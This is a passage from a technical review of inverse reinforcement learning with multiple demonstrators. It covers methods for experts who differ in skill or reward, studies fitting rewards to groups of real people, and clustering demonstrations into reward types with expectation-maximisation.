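| Each knows one different portal | Feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL gives high reward to whatever the experts do often, and 19 of the 20 specialists walk past any given portal. The feasible-set method allows for these skipped portals because it permits every expert a shortfall of 0.1.

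The same researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the other four. With the feasible-set method, the trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

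In both experiments the demonstrators had the same goal and differed only in what they knew. If the εₖ are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. They describe this as a heuristic and leave a more principled choice to future work.

### Estimating skill from the demonstrations

An alternative is to estimate skill and reward together. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each expert i a precision βᵢ, the inverse temperature, and a personal deviation eᵢ from the common reward weights θ. Expert i acts soft-optimally for the weights θ + eᵢ. (They write the deviation as ε, which is already used here for Kim and colleagues' bounds.) The method chooses θ, the deviations and the precisions to maximise the likelihood of all the demonstrations.

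The behaviour depends on these quantities only through the product βᵢ(θ + eᵢ). For any θ, suitable deviations reproduce the same products, so the likelihood does not constrain the common reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is one of several maximisers, and they warn that the method could settle on a common reward of zero and attribute all the behaviour to deviations. To prevent this, they penalise the size of the deviations. The penalty isn't quite enough, because multiplying every precision by 10 and dividing θ and every eᵢ by 10 leaves the behaviour unchanged and cuts a squared penalty to a hundredth of its value. Fixing the scale requires further information, such as a known precision for one expert.

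In a simulated grid world with five experts, the method's policies earned on average 30.3% more than those of maximum entropy IRL. The simulation drew the deviations independently around zero, as in the model of like-minded experts, so they tended to cancel. Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined a simulated expert with recordings of human players on two Atari games. The method scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for a version without precisions or deviations. These scores measure how well the policy plays. They examined the recovered reward only in the grid world, where it was closer to the true reward than the one from ordinary IRL.

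### When the second expert is not making a mistake

An example with one state and three actions, a, b and c, can show what these methods return when two competent experts want different things. Each expert's rewards are nonnegative and sum to one, following Kim and colleagues' scaling. Expert 1 has rewards of 0.7 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.2 for c, and always chooses a. Expert 2 has rewards of 0.1 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c, and always chooses b.

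If the analyst considers both experts optimal and sets both bounds to zero, expert 1's constraint requires a to be at least as good as b and c, and expert 2's requires b to be at least as good as a and c. The rewards that satisfy both constraints make a and b equally good and c no better. They range from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and include neither expert's own reward.

The intersection always contains the constant rewards, so the analyst can't detect the problem by finding it empty. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues maximise how much more the experts earn on average than a poor baseline policy. If the baseline chooses at random, this method selects (1/2, 1/2, 0), which makes c worthless even though each expert prefers c to the other's favourite.

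Suppose the analyst thinks expert 2 is less skilled and raises that expert's bound to 0.6. Expert 1's reward becomes feasible, because always choosing b falls short by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 under that reward, which equals the new bound. Action a is then at least as good as the others under every reward in the set, and expert 2 appears to be pursuing the same reward as expert 1 with less skill. If the analyst had raised expert 1's bound instead, the result would have favored b. The two cases use the same demonstrations and differ only in the analyst's opinion about who is skilled.

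Raising both bounds to 0.6 keeps both experts' rewards in the set. But it also adds (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which makes c the best action, so we can no longer tell from the set which action to recommend.

Estimating the precisions doesn't avoid the problem. If the experts may differ only in precision, the likelihood is highest when a is very slightly better than b, c is much worse, and expert 1 is precise enough to notice the difference between a and b while expert 2 is not. The roles could equally be reversed, and if one expert has more recorded choices, the model estimates that expert to be the more skilled. If the model also includes deviations and fixes both precisions at the same value, the penalty puts the common reward halfway between the experts, where a and b are again equally good.

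### Evidence from outside the demonstrations

Repeating a task helps separate random error from a stable difference. If expert 2 could not tell a from b, they would choose b about half the time. The probability of choosing b twenty times in a row would be about one in a million, so an analyst who saw this could reject that explanation. The feasible-set method doesn't use this evidence, because its constraints involve only average reward. But repetition cannot show whether a stable difference is a preference or a stable mistake. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a portal and a driver who dislikes it will both pass it every time.

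The analyst needs other information to tell these explanations apart. One option is to tell the driver about the portal and observe again, since a driver who didn't know about it should start using it and one who dislikes it should not. Independent measures of skill can also supply the bounds that Kim and colleagues need. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* gives the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young talents, whose lap times could indicate how far each falls short. But lap times measure skill only if the drivers are trying to be fast, which is itself an assumption about their reward.

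Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to separate what people want from how they go wrong. Expert 2, for example, may want b and choose well, want anything but b and always choose the worst action, or choose b regardless of any reward. All three accounts fit every choice in the record and are about equally simple. A more realistic account, in which the expert wants a but mistakes b for it, is more complicated because it has to describe both a goal and an error. The analyst therefore has to assume something about what counts as a mistake, and collecting more demonstrations will not test that assumption.

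## How far people's rewards differ, and how to collect demonstrations that show it

Most experiments so far have used simulated experts, and whoever writes a simulation decides whether its experts share a reward. Few studies have fitted models to several groups of real people and compared the results. Three that did covered students, rail travellers and players of an online game.

In *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied undergraduates who practised probability problems with a computer tutor. For each problem, the students chose whether to solve it alone, watch the tutor solve it, or share the work. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a Swiss survey in which each traveller chose nine times between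 two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and interval between trains.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited US residents who identified as White or Latino to play a cooking game. Players earned points by delivering onion soups. They could also spend time passing onions to a second player, secretly controlled by a computer, who had to walk further to fetch them.

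| Study | People | Groups | Difference between groups | Check on held-out behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 53 students, selected from 128 | 4, found by clustering (25, 13, 11 and 4 people) | Separate policies predict 79.5% of choices, a single policy 73.7% | Yes, including a class from a later year |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 388 travellers | 3, found by clustering (about 262, 88 and 38 people) | Main weight on comfort (0.92), time (0.70) or cost (0.89), out of a total of 1 | None |
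| Oliveira and colleagues | 300 players | 2, set in advance (190 White, 110 Latino) | Reward when the other player has an onion is 0.08 (White) or 0.27 (Latino), against 1 for an onion in one's own pot | None with people |

### Differences that the method could have produced

The student data provide the best evidence that grouping people improves predictions. In their stricter test, Islam and colleagues fitted five groups to 24 students from 2021 and predicted the choices of 29 students from 2022. They got 74.5% right, against 66.9% with a single policy. However, they used the 2022 students' own records to sort them into the groups. If the choices used for sorting also counted in the score, part of the gain came from picking the best of five policies for each student after seeing that student's choices.

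Students in different groups may still want the same things. The method fits a policy to each group without modeling a reward, so differences in prior knowledge, or in beliefs about what helps, could produce the same groups. The four groups in the main analysis did not differ significantly in test scores, learning gains or training time, possibly because the analysis included only students who stayed in the top third of the class or moved up a third between the first and last tests.

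They also conclude that students care more about learning than about saving time. A policy trained to maximise learning gains predicted 37.6% of the students' choices, and one that also rewarded speed predicted 29.6%. Random guessing among three options would get 33% right, so these figures are weak evidence of what the students wanted.

For the rail travellers, the form of the reward matters more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require it to be a weighted average of three scores, for time, cost and comfort. A single pooled reward agrees with 80.7% of the choices and puts almost all its weight on comfort. Splitting the travellers into three groups raises agreement to 84.5%. But the method had more freedom in setting the comfort score than the other two. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of comparisons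 where neither route won on both, the method could set the comfort scores to whatever best fitted the choices. The researchers suspect that this explains the weight on comfort, and it could also have enlarged the biggest group.

Without the three scores, a single neural network fitted to all the travellers' choices agreed with 96.4% of them. This doesn't show that the travellers share a reward, because each compared different routes, and a flexible enough function can memorise the choices of people who disagree. No choices were held out for testing, so neither figure shows whether the travellers' rewards differ. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to sequential decisions and holds out half of each agent's comparisons, but its agents are artificial.

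In the cooking game, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup in the first round, and White players shared 0.14. The difference is statistically clear, but the reported F-statistic of 11.81 implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variance in sharing. Some of the remaining variance is noise, since a round lasted only 60 seconds, but using a single reward for each group ignores any real differences among its members.

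The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players, and gender itself had some influence on sharing. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance. The learned rewards also depend on features the researchers picked by hand. Points had no cash value, so players lost no money by helping, and Oliveira and colleagues note that this may have enlarged the difference between the groups.

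Oliveira and colleagues then used each group's reward to train software agents for six new kitchens and for a task about giving away money. The agent trained with the Latino group's reward shared more every time. No people took part in these tests, so the results show that the rewards lead to different behaviour in new environments, but not that the two groups would behave that way. The researchers propose running the donation task with human players next.

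### Different settings, different people

Pooling demonstrations identifies more of a reward when the experts' environments differ, but people in different environments often have different values. This is partly because people choose environments that suit them. A driver who hates traffic may move to a smaller city, and one who hates long trips may move to a denser one. Environments can also change people's values. Drivers who have paid tolls for years may mind them less than drivers who have never paid one.

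The cooking game included an experiment on this second process. In the second round, every player moved to the harder kitchen, and the researchers randomly gave half of them a partner who passed them onions. Back in the easier kitchen, the players who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the other players' sharing did not change significantly. One minute with a generous partner had an effect of the same order as the difference between the cultural groups. That difference was significant only in the first round. The experiment doesn't show whether the players' rewards had changed or whether they were returning a favour.

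The rail survey shows how hard it can be to tell whether a choice reflects the person or the setting. About 20 of the roughly 35 business travellers belong to the group that puts most weight on time. Perhaps people who value time take jobs that involve travel. But if employers pay for business trips, the same people might choose the cheaper train when they go shopping. The cost group does contain more shoppers than expected, but only about six instead of three. Each traveller reported only one trip purpose, so the survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

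Suppose the analyst has data from two cities, each with the same two places, A and B. All drivers have γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. In the first city, drivers always end up where they intended. In the second, a dispatcher overrules them 30% of the time and sends them to the other place. As before, p is the bonus for choosing A, and q − p is the bonus for being there. The log-odds of choosing A are then

first city: x = p + 0.5(q − p)

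second city: x = p + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3)(q − p) = p + 0.2(q − p)

The link between a choice and its result is weaker in the second city, which affects these equations in the same way as a lower discount factor. Suppose q = 2 for drivers in the first city, q = 1 for drivers in the second, and p = 0 for both. The table shows how often the drivers choose A and what an analyst who pools the two cities would infer.

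| Who drives in each city | Choose A, first city | Choose A, second city | Inferred p | Inferred q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own residents | 73.1% | 55.0% | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| A resident of the first city, in both | 73.1% | 59.9% | 0 | 2 |
| A resident of the second city, in both | 62.2% | 55.0% | 0 | 1 |
| Equal numbers of both, one city each, at random | 67.7% | 57.4% | 0.01 | 1.47 |

The usual data set looks like the first row. Pooling distorts the reward in the same way as it did for the patient and impatient drivers who disagreed, and again the surplus equations can't be used to detect the distortion.

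When the analyst observes the same driver in both cities, both sets of demonstrations share one reward, provided the driver's reward is stable over time. The two cities must still differ enough to satisfy the rank condition. The analyst can use any surplus equations to test whether the driver's reward stayed the same and whether the model of choice is right.

Random assignment also helps when each driver sees only one city. The two groups then have the same mix of rewards on average, so the pooled estimate is close to the drivers' average reward, here p = 0 and q = 1.5. The estimate is slightly off because averaging choice frequencies is not quite the same as averaging log-odds. But we can't tell from this data that the average combines drivers with q = 1 and drivers with q = 2.

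An analyst who can't send drivers to the other city might look for drivers who moved there of their own accord, since their records also show the same person in both cities. But a new job or a new baby may have both prompted the move and changed how much the driver values time, and people who move may differ from those who stay.

### The same person in a sequence of tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what a learner can infer from one person who does many tasks. They write the person's reward in task t as

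θ* + Rₜ

where θ* is a fixed personal reward for each state, and Rₜ is a task reward that the learner knows. For a driver, θ* might include courtesy to pedestrians, and Rₜ the reward for parking in a particular space. The person always acts optimally for the sum.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ* by binary search. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which a person in any state can either stay there forever or leave for a reference state whose reward is zero. A person who stays reveals that θ*(s) + Rₜ(s) is at least zero, and one who leaves reveals that it is at most zero. The learner then adjusts Rₜ(s) and asks again, and each answer halves the range of possible values for θ*(s).

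If θ* lies between −1 and 1 in every state, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01, because 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. In general, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of at most ε is proportional to log(1/ε). It does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in all of them. A demonstration here means the person's complete behaviour in a task, which is far more than a single trip.

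The learner may also have to take tasks as they come. In this version, it proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. When the person corrects it, the demonstration excludes at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. The volume shrinks with each correction, but rewards close enough to θ* always remain, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed

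2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown reward values or feature weights. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks follow. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε).

A learner can satisfy the mistake bound without identifying θ*. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything else about the reward. Both results also require a person who never errs. One wrong choice early in the binary search excludes the true value, and later answers can't restore it. A real study would need to repeat its questions and use a model of noisy choice.

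### Choosing the next environment

The two-phase method of Villin and colleagues chooses each new environment based on what the demonstrations so far have left uncertain. It assumes the experts are soft-optimal, so it allows for noisy choices. An earlier section described its results on random problems.

For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there depends on each direction in the reward weights. Adding these matrices over the first k rounds gives H_k, the information collected so far. The information gain of an environment is

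g_k(P) = the largest value of (v·H_P v) / (v·H_k v) over the identifiable directions v

The gain g_k(P) is large when observing the expert in environment P would reveal a direction about which the earlier demonstrations give little information. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is accurate enough, a policy trained on the learned reward falls short in P by at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee, and the method observes the expert there next.

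The gains depend on the unknown reward. In the first phase, the method therefore visits the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate. In the second phase, it always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. If the first phase takes no more than half the rounds, the worst shortfall in any available environment is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

d* d_U / (nm)

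Here n is the number of rounds, m the number of demonstrations per round, d_U the number of identifiable directions, and d* a measure of how noisy the demonstrations are. The corresponding guarantee for a method that cycles through the environments has the number of environments in place of d_U, so with 100 environments and ten identifiable directions, that guarantee is ten times weaker.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with three goals. Choosing mazes by information gain from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting them in turn did with 100. The two-phase version used a third of its demonstrations in the first phase and caught up after about 60, so the first phase may be longer than necessary.

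The method often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the other squares open, a soft-optimal expert wanders evenly among those squares, which shows that none is worth more than the others. Similarly, a closed bridge can show how a driver ranks the other routes.

These guarantees assume that the reward never changes and that the analyst knows the temperature. A wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under the assumed temperature. If a different person drives in each round, the method will treat differences between people as information about a shared reward. It is safer to apply the method to each person separately, or to use it only to choose environments before the study begins. Villin and colleagues describe a version for choosing environments in advance, which calculates the gains as if all the reward weights were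 zero.

### The costs of observing people twice

With a fixed number of sessions, observing everyone twice halves the number of people observed. Suppose an analyst can pay for 400 sessions. Drivers' log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1, each driver differs from the average by the same amount in both cities, and each session adds a sampling error with a standard deviation of 1. If 200 drivers visit each city and nobody visits both, the standard error of the difference between the cities is 0.14. If the same 200 drivers visit both, it falls to 0.10, because each driver's deviation from the average cancels out. But the standard error of the overall average rises from 0.07 to 0.09, and with fewer drivers the analyst is more likely to miss a group as rare as the four students in the smallest cluster.

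Drivers also get tired. Suppose a driver with p = 0 and q = 2 chooses more randomly in the second session, with a temperature of 1.25 instead of 1. An analyst who ignores this infers p = −0.13 and q = 2.13 if the second city comes last, or p = 0.13 and q = 1.47 if the first city does. If half the drivers follow each order, averaging their log-odds gives p = 0 and q = 1.8. This removes the false preference about choosing A, but the estimate of q is still 10% too low.

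Someone still learning their way around a city takes bad routes because they don't know the good ones, and the analyst may mistake this for a preference. Practice trips before recording reduce this problem. Oliveira and colleagues required players to complete three training steps before the first round.

Even when the order is balanced, the first session can still affect the second. In the cooking game, only the generous partner changed players' later behaviour, so a player who met both partners would behave differently depending on who came first. First sessions don't have this problem, so if the analyst assigned the environments at random, first sessions in different environments can be compared directly, as in the last row of the table above.

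Preferences may also change within a session. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) presents a method that divides each person's record into stretches and lets the reward change between them. On one educational and three clinical data sets, it predicted decisions better than the methods it was compared with, including some that keep each person's reward fixed. Changing rewards could explain the improvement, but so could fatigue, learning or the model's extra flexibility. A third session in the first environment would help. If the driver behaves as before, a stable reward is more plausible. If not, something has changed, though the session alone won't show what.

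### A design for two or more environments

Suppose the analyst can recruit 240 drivers and chooses four environments that differ enough to reveal the reward. These could be zones of a city, temporary toll schemes, or road layouts in a driving simulator. Four environments form six pairs, and each pair can be ordered two ways, giving twelve sequences. The analyst randomly assigns 20 drivers to each sequence. Every driver completes practice trips, then a recorded session in each of the two environments and, if the budget allows, a final session in the first again.

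Each environment then has 60 drivers in their first session, and each of the 240 drivers provides a within-person comparison. A single driver's estimate will be rough. In the two-city example, with 100 choices in each city, the estimate of q − p has a standard error of about 1, while the true value for a driver from the first city is 2. Averaging over 100 such drivers reduces the standard error to about 0.1.

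The lottery protects the comparison only if drivers stay in the study. If drivers who dislike tolls leave when they draw the toll scheme, those who remain have again chosen their setting. The analyst should record who drops out of each sequence and compare the dropouts' first sessions with those of the drivers who stayed.

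## Sorting demonstrations into groups with different rewards

An analyst may believe that drivers want different things without knowing who wants what. The demonstrations may contain enough information to sort the drivers into reward types, groups whose members the analyst treats as having the same reward. But estimating a type's reward requires knowing its members, and identifying the members requires knowing the reward. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, handled this circularity with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when labels are missing. EM starts from a guess and alternates between estimating each type's reward and working out which drivers belong to it.

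### One round of expectation-maximisation

Let there be K types, and let f_k be the share of experts who belong to type k. Experts of that type follow the soft-optimal policy π_k for the type's reward. The probability of everything expert i chose, given the states the expert passed through, is

P_i = Σ f_k Π π_k(a|s)

The sum is over types and the product is over the expert's recorded choices. If all types face the same dynamics, the transition probabilities multiply every term by the same number and can be left out. Fitting the mixture means finding the shares and rewards that maximize the product of all the P_i.

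Each round of EM has two steps. The first uses the current guess to calculate the probability that expert i belongs to type k:

z_ik = f_k Π π_k(a|s) / P_i

The second step uses these probabilities as weights. The new f_k is the average of z_ik over all experts. The new reward for type k maximises Σ z_ik log π_k(a|s), where the sum is over all experts and choices. This is maximum-likelihood IRL with each expert weighted by z_ik. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the analyst stops when it no longer rises.

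In the two-state town, suppose half the drivers are type A, who stay in state A 80% of the time, and half are type B, who stay there 20% of the time. With γ = 0.5, λ = 1 and p = 0, these rates correspond to q = 2.77 for type A and q = −2.77 for type B. A driver makes five choices in state A and stays four times. Any particular sequence with four stays has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 under type A and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013 under type B. The probability that the driver is type A is therefore 0.0819/0.0832 = 0.985.

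The table does the same calculation for four drivers with five choices each.

| Stays out of five | Probability of type A | Probability of type B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.985 |

The weights for type A add up to 2.20, so its new share is 2.20/4, or 55%. Its new staying rate is the weighted number of stays, 9.35, divided by the weighted number of choices, 11.0, which is 85%. The same calculation gives a staying rate of 29% for type B. The next round starts from the new rewards, q = 3.47 for type A and q = −1.75 for type B. Refitting a reward takes one line of arithmetic in the town, but in a road network it means solving a full IRL problem for every type in every round.

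Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with puddles. Of the twelve paths, five came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. A path that misses the puddles fits both experts, so the algorithm divided such paths between types. They allowed for five types, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies.

In a second test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding collisions or hitting every car. Given a new recording, the method calculates the probability that it belongs to each type, averages the types' rewards weighted by these probabilities, and finds the best policy for the average. This worked better than treating all the recordings as coming from a single expert or learning from the new recording alone. Averaging requires the types' rewards to be on the same scale, which they are if every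 type has the same known temperature. Shaping terms don't harm the average in the original environment, but they can in a new one.

### Sorting people or sorting trips

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sort trajectories rather than drivers, because the same driver may be going shopping one day and late for a meeting the next. An analyst who assumes that a person's reward is stable can multiply the probabilities over all of that person's trips. If the five choices in the example came from five separate trips, each stay on its own would give type A a probability of only 0.8.

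Ramponi and colleagues made this assumption in their 2020 method, Σ-GIRL. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) explains that Σ-GIRL is given the agent that produced each trajectory and groups the agents. It needs several trajectories from each agent because it measures how much an agent's behaviour varies.

The assumption of a single reward can also fail within one trip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) gives the example of a driver heading for lunch who leaves the highway when an electronic toll takes effect. Its model lets the expert switch between rewards along the way. One reward could still explain the detour if the state included the toll.

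### When the data can reveal the types

With one recorded choice per driver, drivers of types A and B together stay half the time. A single type of driver who doesn't care where they are would produce the same data, and no number of drivers would be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

With two choices per driver, the probability of staying twice is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all drivers are indifferent. The share of drivers who choose differently the second time is 32%, compared with 50% if all are indifferent. With 100 drivers, that gap is more than three standard errors. The analyst then knows that the drivers differ, but not what the types are, because the results for two choices would be about the same if 69% of drivers stayed 70% of the time and 31% stayed 5% of the time.

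A third choice from each driver distinguishes the two explanations. Under the original types, 24% of drivers stay exactly two times out of three, compared with 31% under the alternative. If there are two types with constant staying rates, three choices per driver determine both rates and the share of drivers in each type.

*Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) extended this to more types and to people whose circumstances change. Three periods are enough if the dynamics are the same for all types, the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types, and the types respond differently enough to those circumstances. If people's last choice also directly affects their next one, the theorem requires six periods. An earlier version, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models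 of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), states that the three-period result also requires that any state can follow any other in a single step, which is not true of any road network.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the six-period result, which applied researchers, including Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), often cite. That result recovers how the types behave after each observation, but not which behaviours after different observations belong to the same type.

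Suppose that in each place in the town, half of the drivers stay 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Some drivers might like staying put and others moving, or some might prefer A and others B. These two populations would produce the same rates in each place but share no rewards. To infer which rewards the drivers have, the analyst has to follow the same drivers from one place to the other.

Higgins and Jochmans use such connections to prove that four consecutive observations are enough, where an observation can combine a state and a choice. After every observation, the types' probabilities for the next observation must be linearly independent, so that no type's probabilities are a mixture of the others'. The types must also differ in how likely they are to return to each observation by some route, and every type must be able to move between one common observation and each of the others.

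Under these conditions, the number of types equals the rank of a matrix of observed frequencies. Four observations can distinguish at most as many types as there are different possible observations. The town has four possible observations, since each of its two places allows two choices. But moves there always succeed, so each observation determines the next place and only the next choice can vary, which lowers the limit to two types.

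### How long each record must be

Even an analyst who knows the types exactly can assign a driver to the wrong one. With five choices per driver, the analyst would misplace about 58 out of 1,000 drivers of types A and B. With 21 choices, the expected number falls to about one.

Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, give a lower limit on such errors. A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and a driver with a fixed policy produces one. For two types with the same dynamics, their measure of how much the types differ becomes

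D = Σ d(s) Σ π₁(a|s) log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s))

where d(s) is the share of time that drivers of the first type spend in state s. The first sum is over states and the second over actions. States that drivers rarely visit contribute little to D, as do states in which both types behave alike. To sort all of N records correctly, the length of each record times D must grow at least in proportion to log N.

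D is 0.83 for staying rates of 80% and 20%, and 0.08 for rates of 60% and 40%. Misplacing only one driver in a thousand takes 21 choices per driver in the first case and about 230 in the second. If drivers on a road network disagree only about tolls, the only choices that help the analyst sort them are those where they can pay or avoid a toll.

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, show that many short records can partly make up for the lack of long ones. Their method first combines all the records to find the few directions in which the types' transition probabilities differ. It then compares records only along those directions, which removes much of the noise. Ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on how distinct and how common the types are, it sorts every record correctly if there are K²|S| of them and each lasts K^1.5 mixing times. (The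 mixing time is roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started.)

In a test with 1,000 records from two versions of a 64-square grid, the method sorted 96.6% correctly, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starting points. The two versions had different dynamics but the same policy, whereas drivers in one city have the same dynamics but different policies. An analyst can still use the Markov chain form of the method for these drivers by treating each state-action pair as a single state. But if the data came from two cities, the method might just separate the cities.

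### Choosing the number of types

EM requires choosing the number of types in advance. Adding a type never lowers the best attainable likelihood on the data used for fitting, so that likelihood alone cannot be used to choose the number. The usual correction is to subtract a penalty for each extra parameter, but Kausik and colleagues cite a result by Fitzpatrick and Stewart that likelihood-based choices can give the wrong number even with infinite data. They suggest counting the large eigenvalues of a matrix built from the transition frequencies, a practical method related to Higgins and Jochmans's rank.

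A Dirichlet process prior makes the number of types part of what the analyst infers. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined one with Bayesian IRL, which estimates a probability distribution over rewards. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same prior with neural-network rewards. Their method reconsiders one demonstration at a time. Before it looks at the choices in that demonstration, the prior probabilities are

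existing type k: M_k / (M − 1 + α)

new type: α / (M − 1 + α)

where M is the number of demonstrations and M_k is the number of others already in type k. The method multiplies these by the probability of the demonstration under each type, draws a type at random from the result, and updates the rewards. It deletes any type that becomes empty.

The concentration parameter α controls how readily new types appear. With 100 demonstrations and α = 1, a new type has a prior probability of 1%. Adding up these probabilities as the demonstrations arrive one by one gives an expected total of about five types among 100 demonstrations and between seven and eight among 1,000. The prior therefore still includes an assumption about the number of types, which changes with the size of the data set.

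Bighashdel and colleagues varied the true number of rewards from one to six in a simulated grid world. Versions that fixed the number of types at two or five performed worse when that number was wrong, while the adaptive method was less sensitive to the true number. With three true rewards, the best values of α were between 0.5 and 1. Lower values produced fewer types and higher values produced more, and both led to worse policies. These tests used only artificial data, so a suitable α for real drivers is unknown.

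An analyst can also fit mixtures with one, two, three or more types and compare the probabilities they assign to the choices of drivers left out of the fit. For types A and B with five choices per driver, the correct mixture's log-likelihood is on average 0.43 higher per driver than that of a single indifferent type. The analyst has to score each driver's choices jointly. If the analyst scores every choice separately, using only the types' shares, the mixture predicts a staying rate of 50% each time and does no better than the single type.

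Even a held-out score can be a poor guide to the number of rewards. In simulations with three true types, Snoswell and colleagues report that sorting was most accurate when they fitted three types, and that the rewards stopped improving there. But the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, generally rose as they fitted more types, so choosing by that score would favour a single type.

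### Starting points

EM climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, and a mixture can have many peaks. For example, if all the types start with the same reward and equal shares, every driver is equally likely to belong to each type, and the types stay identical. A less obvious failure is for one type to combine two real groups while two other types split a third group.

Snoswell and colleagues instead start by clustering the trajectories. They add up the discounted features along each trajectory, as in feature matching, and apply a standard algorithm to these totals, such as k-means, which groups points around K centres. Each cluster then gives a first estimate of one type's share and reward. The reward weights can be the cluster's average feature totals or come from a separate IRL fit.

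Their theory requires the clusters to be far enough apart. Write F(τ) for the feature totals of trajectory τ. For any two typical trajectories τ and τ₁ of one type, and any trajectory τ₂ from outside that type, there must be a margin d above zero such that

F(τ)·(F(τ₁) − F(τ₂)) ≥ d

For example, suppose tunnel trips have speed and view totals of (1, 0) and bridge trips have (0, 1). The tunnel has a margin of 1 when compared with the bridge and 0.5 when compared with a road that scores (0.5, 0.5). Typical trajectories of each type must also lie close together, and atypical ones must make up less than half.

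Under these assumptions, the first round of EM changes the membership probabilities by at most

2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1)/(β + K − 1)

where δ is the share of trajectories that the clustering handles badly and β grows exponentially with the margin. The change is the sum of the absolute changes in a trajectory's probabilities, averaged over trajectories, and so can be at most 2. With three types, δ = 0.05 and β = 100, the bound is 0.14. Snoswell and colleagues call such a start near-optimal, but the theorem shows only that EM will barely move from it at first. It doesn't show that the rewards are close to the true ones.

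One way to measure the error in the fitted types is to match them to the true types. The loss for pairing true type i with fitted type j is how much reward an expert of type i would give up by following the best policy for reward j. If the shares differ, types are split between several partners to minimize the total loss, weighted by share. Suppose two true types each have a share of 0.5 and the fitted types have shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The best match may pair all of the first true type with the larger fitted type at a loss of 0. The second true type is then split, with 0.2 matched to the larger fitted type at a loss of 6 and 0.3 to the smaller at a loss of 1. The total error is 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5.

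Snoswell and colleagues ran 100 simulations on grids with three kinds of terrain. Each of three types of expert preferred a different terrain, and each simulation had 100 demonstrations. The table gives averages, and lower is better in every column.

| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Held-out negative log-likelihood | Sorting error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
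| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Clusters, separate IRL fits | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
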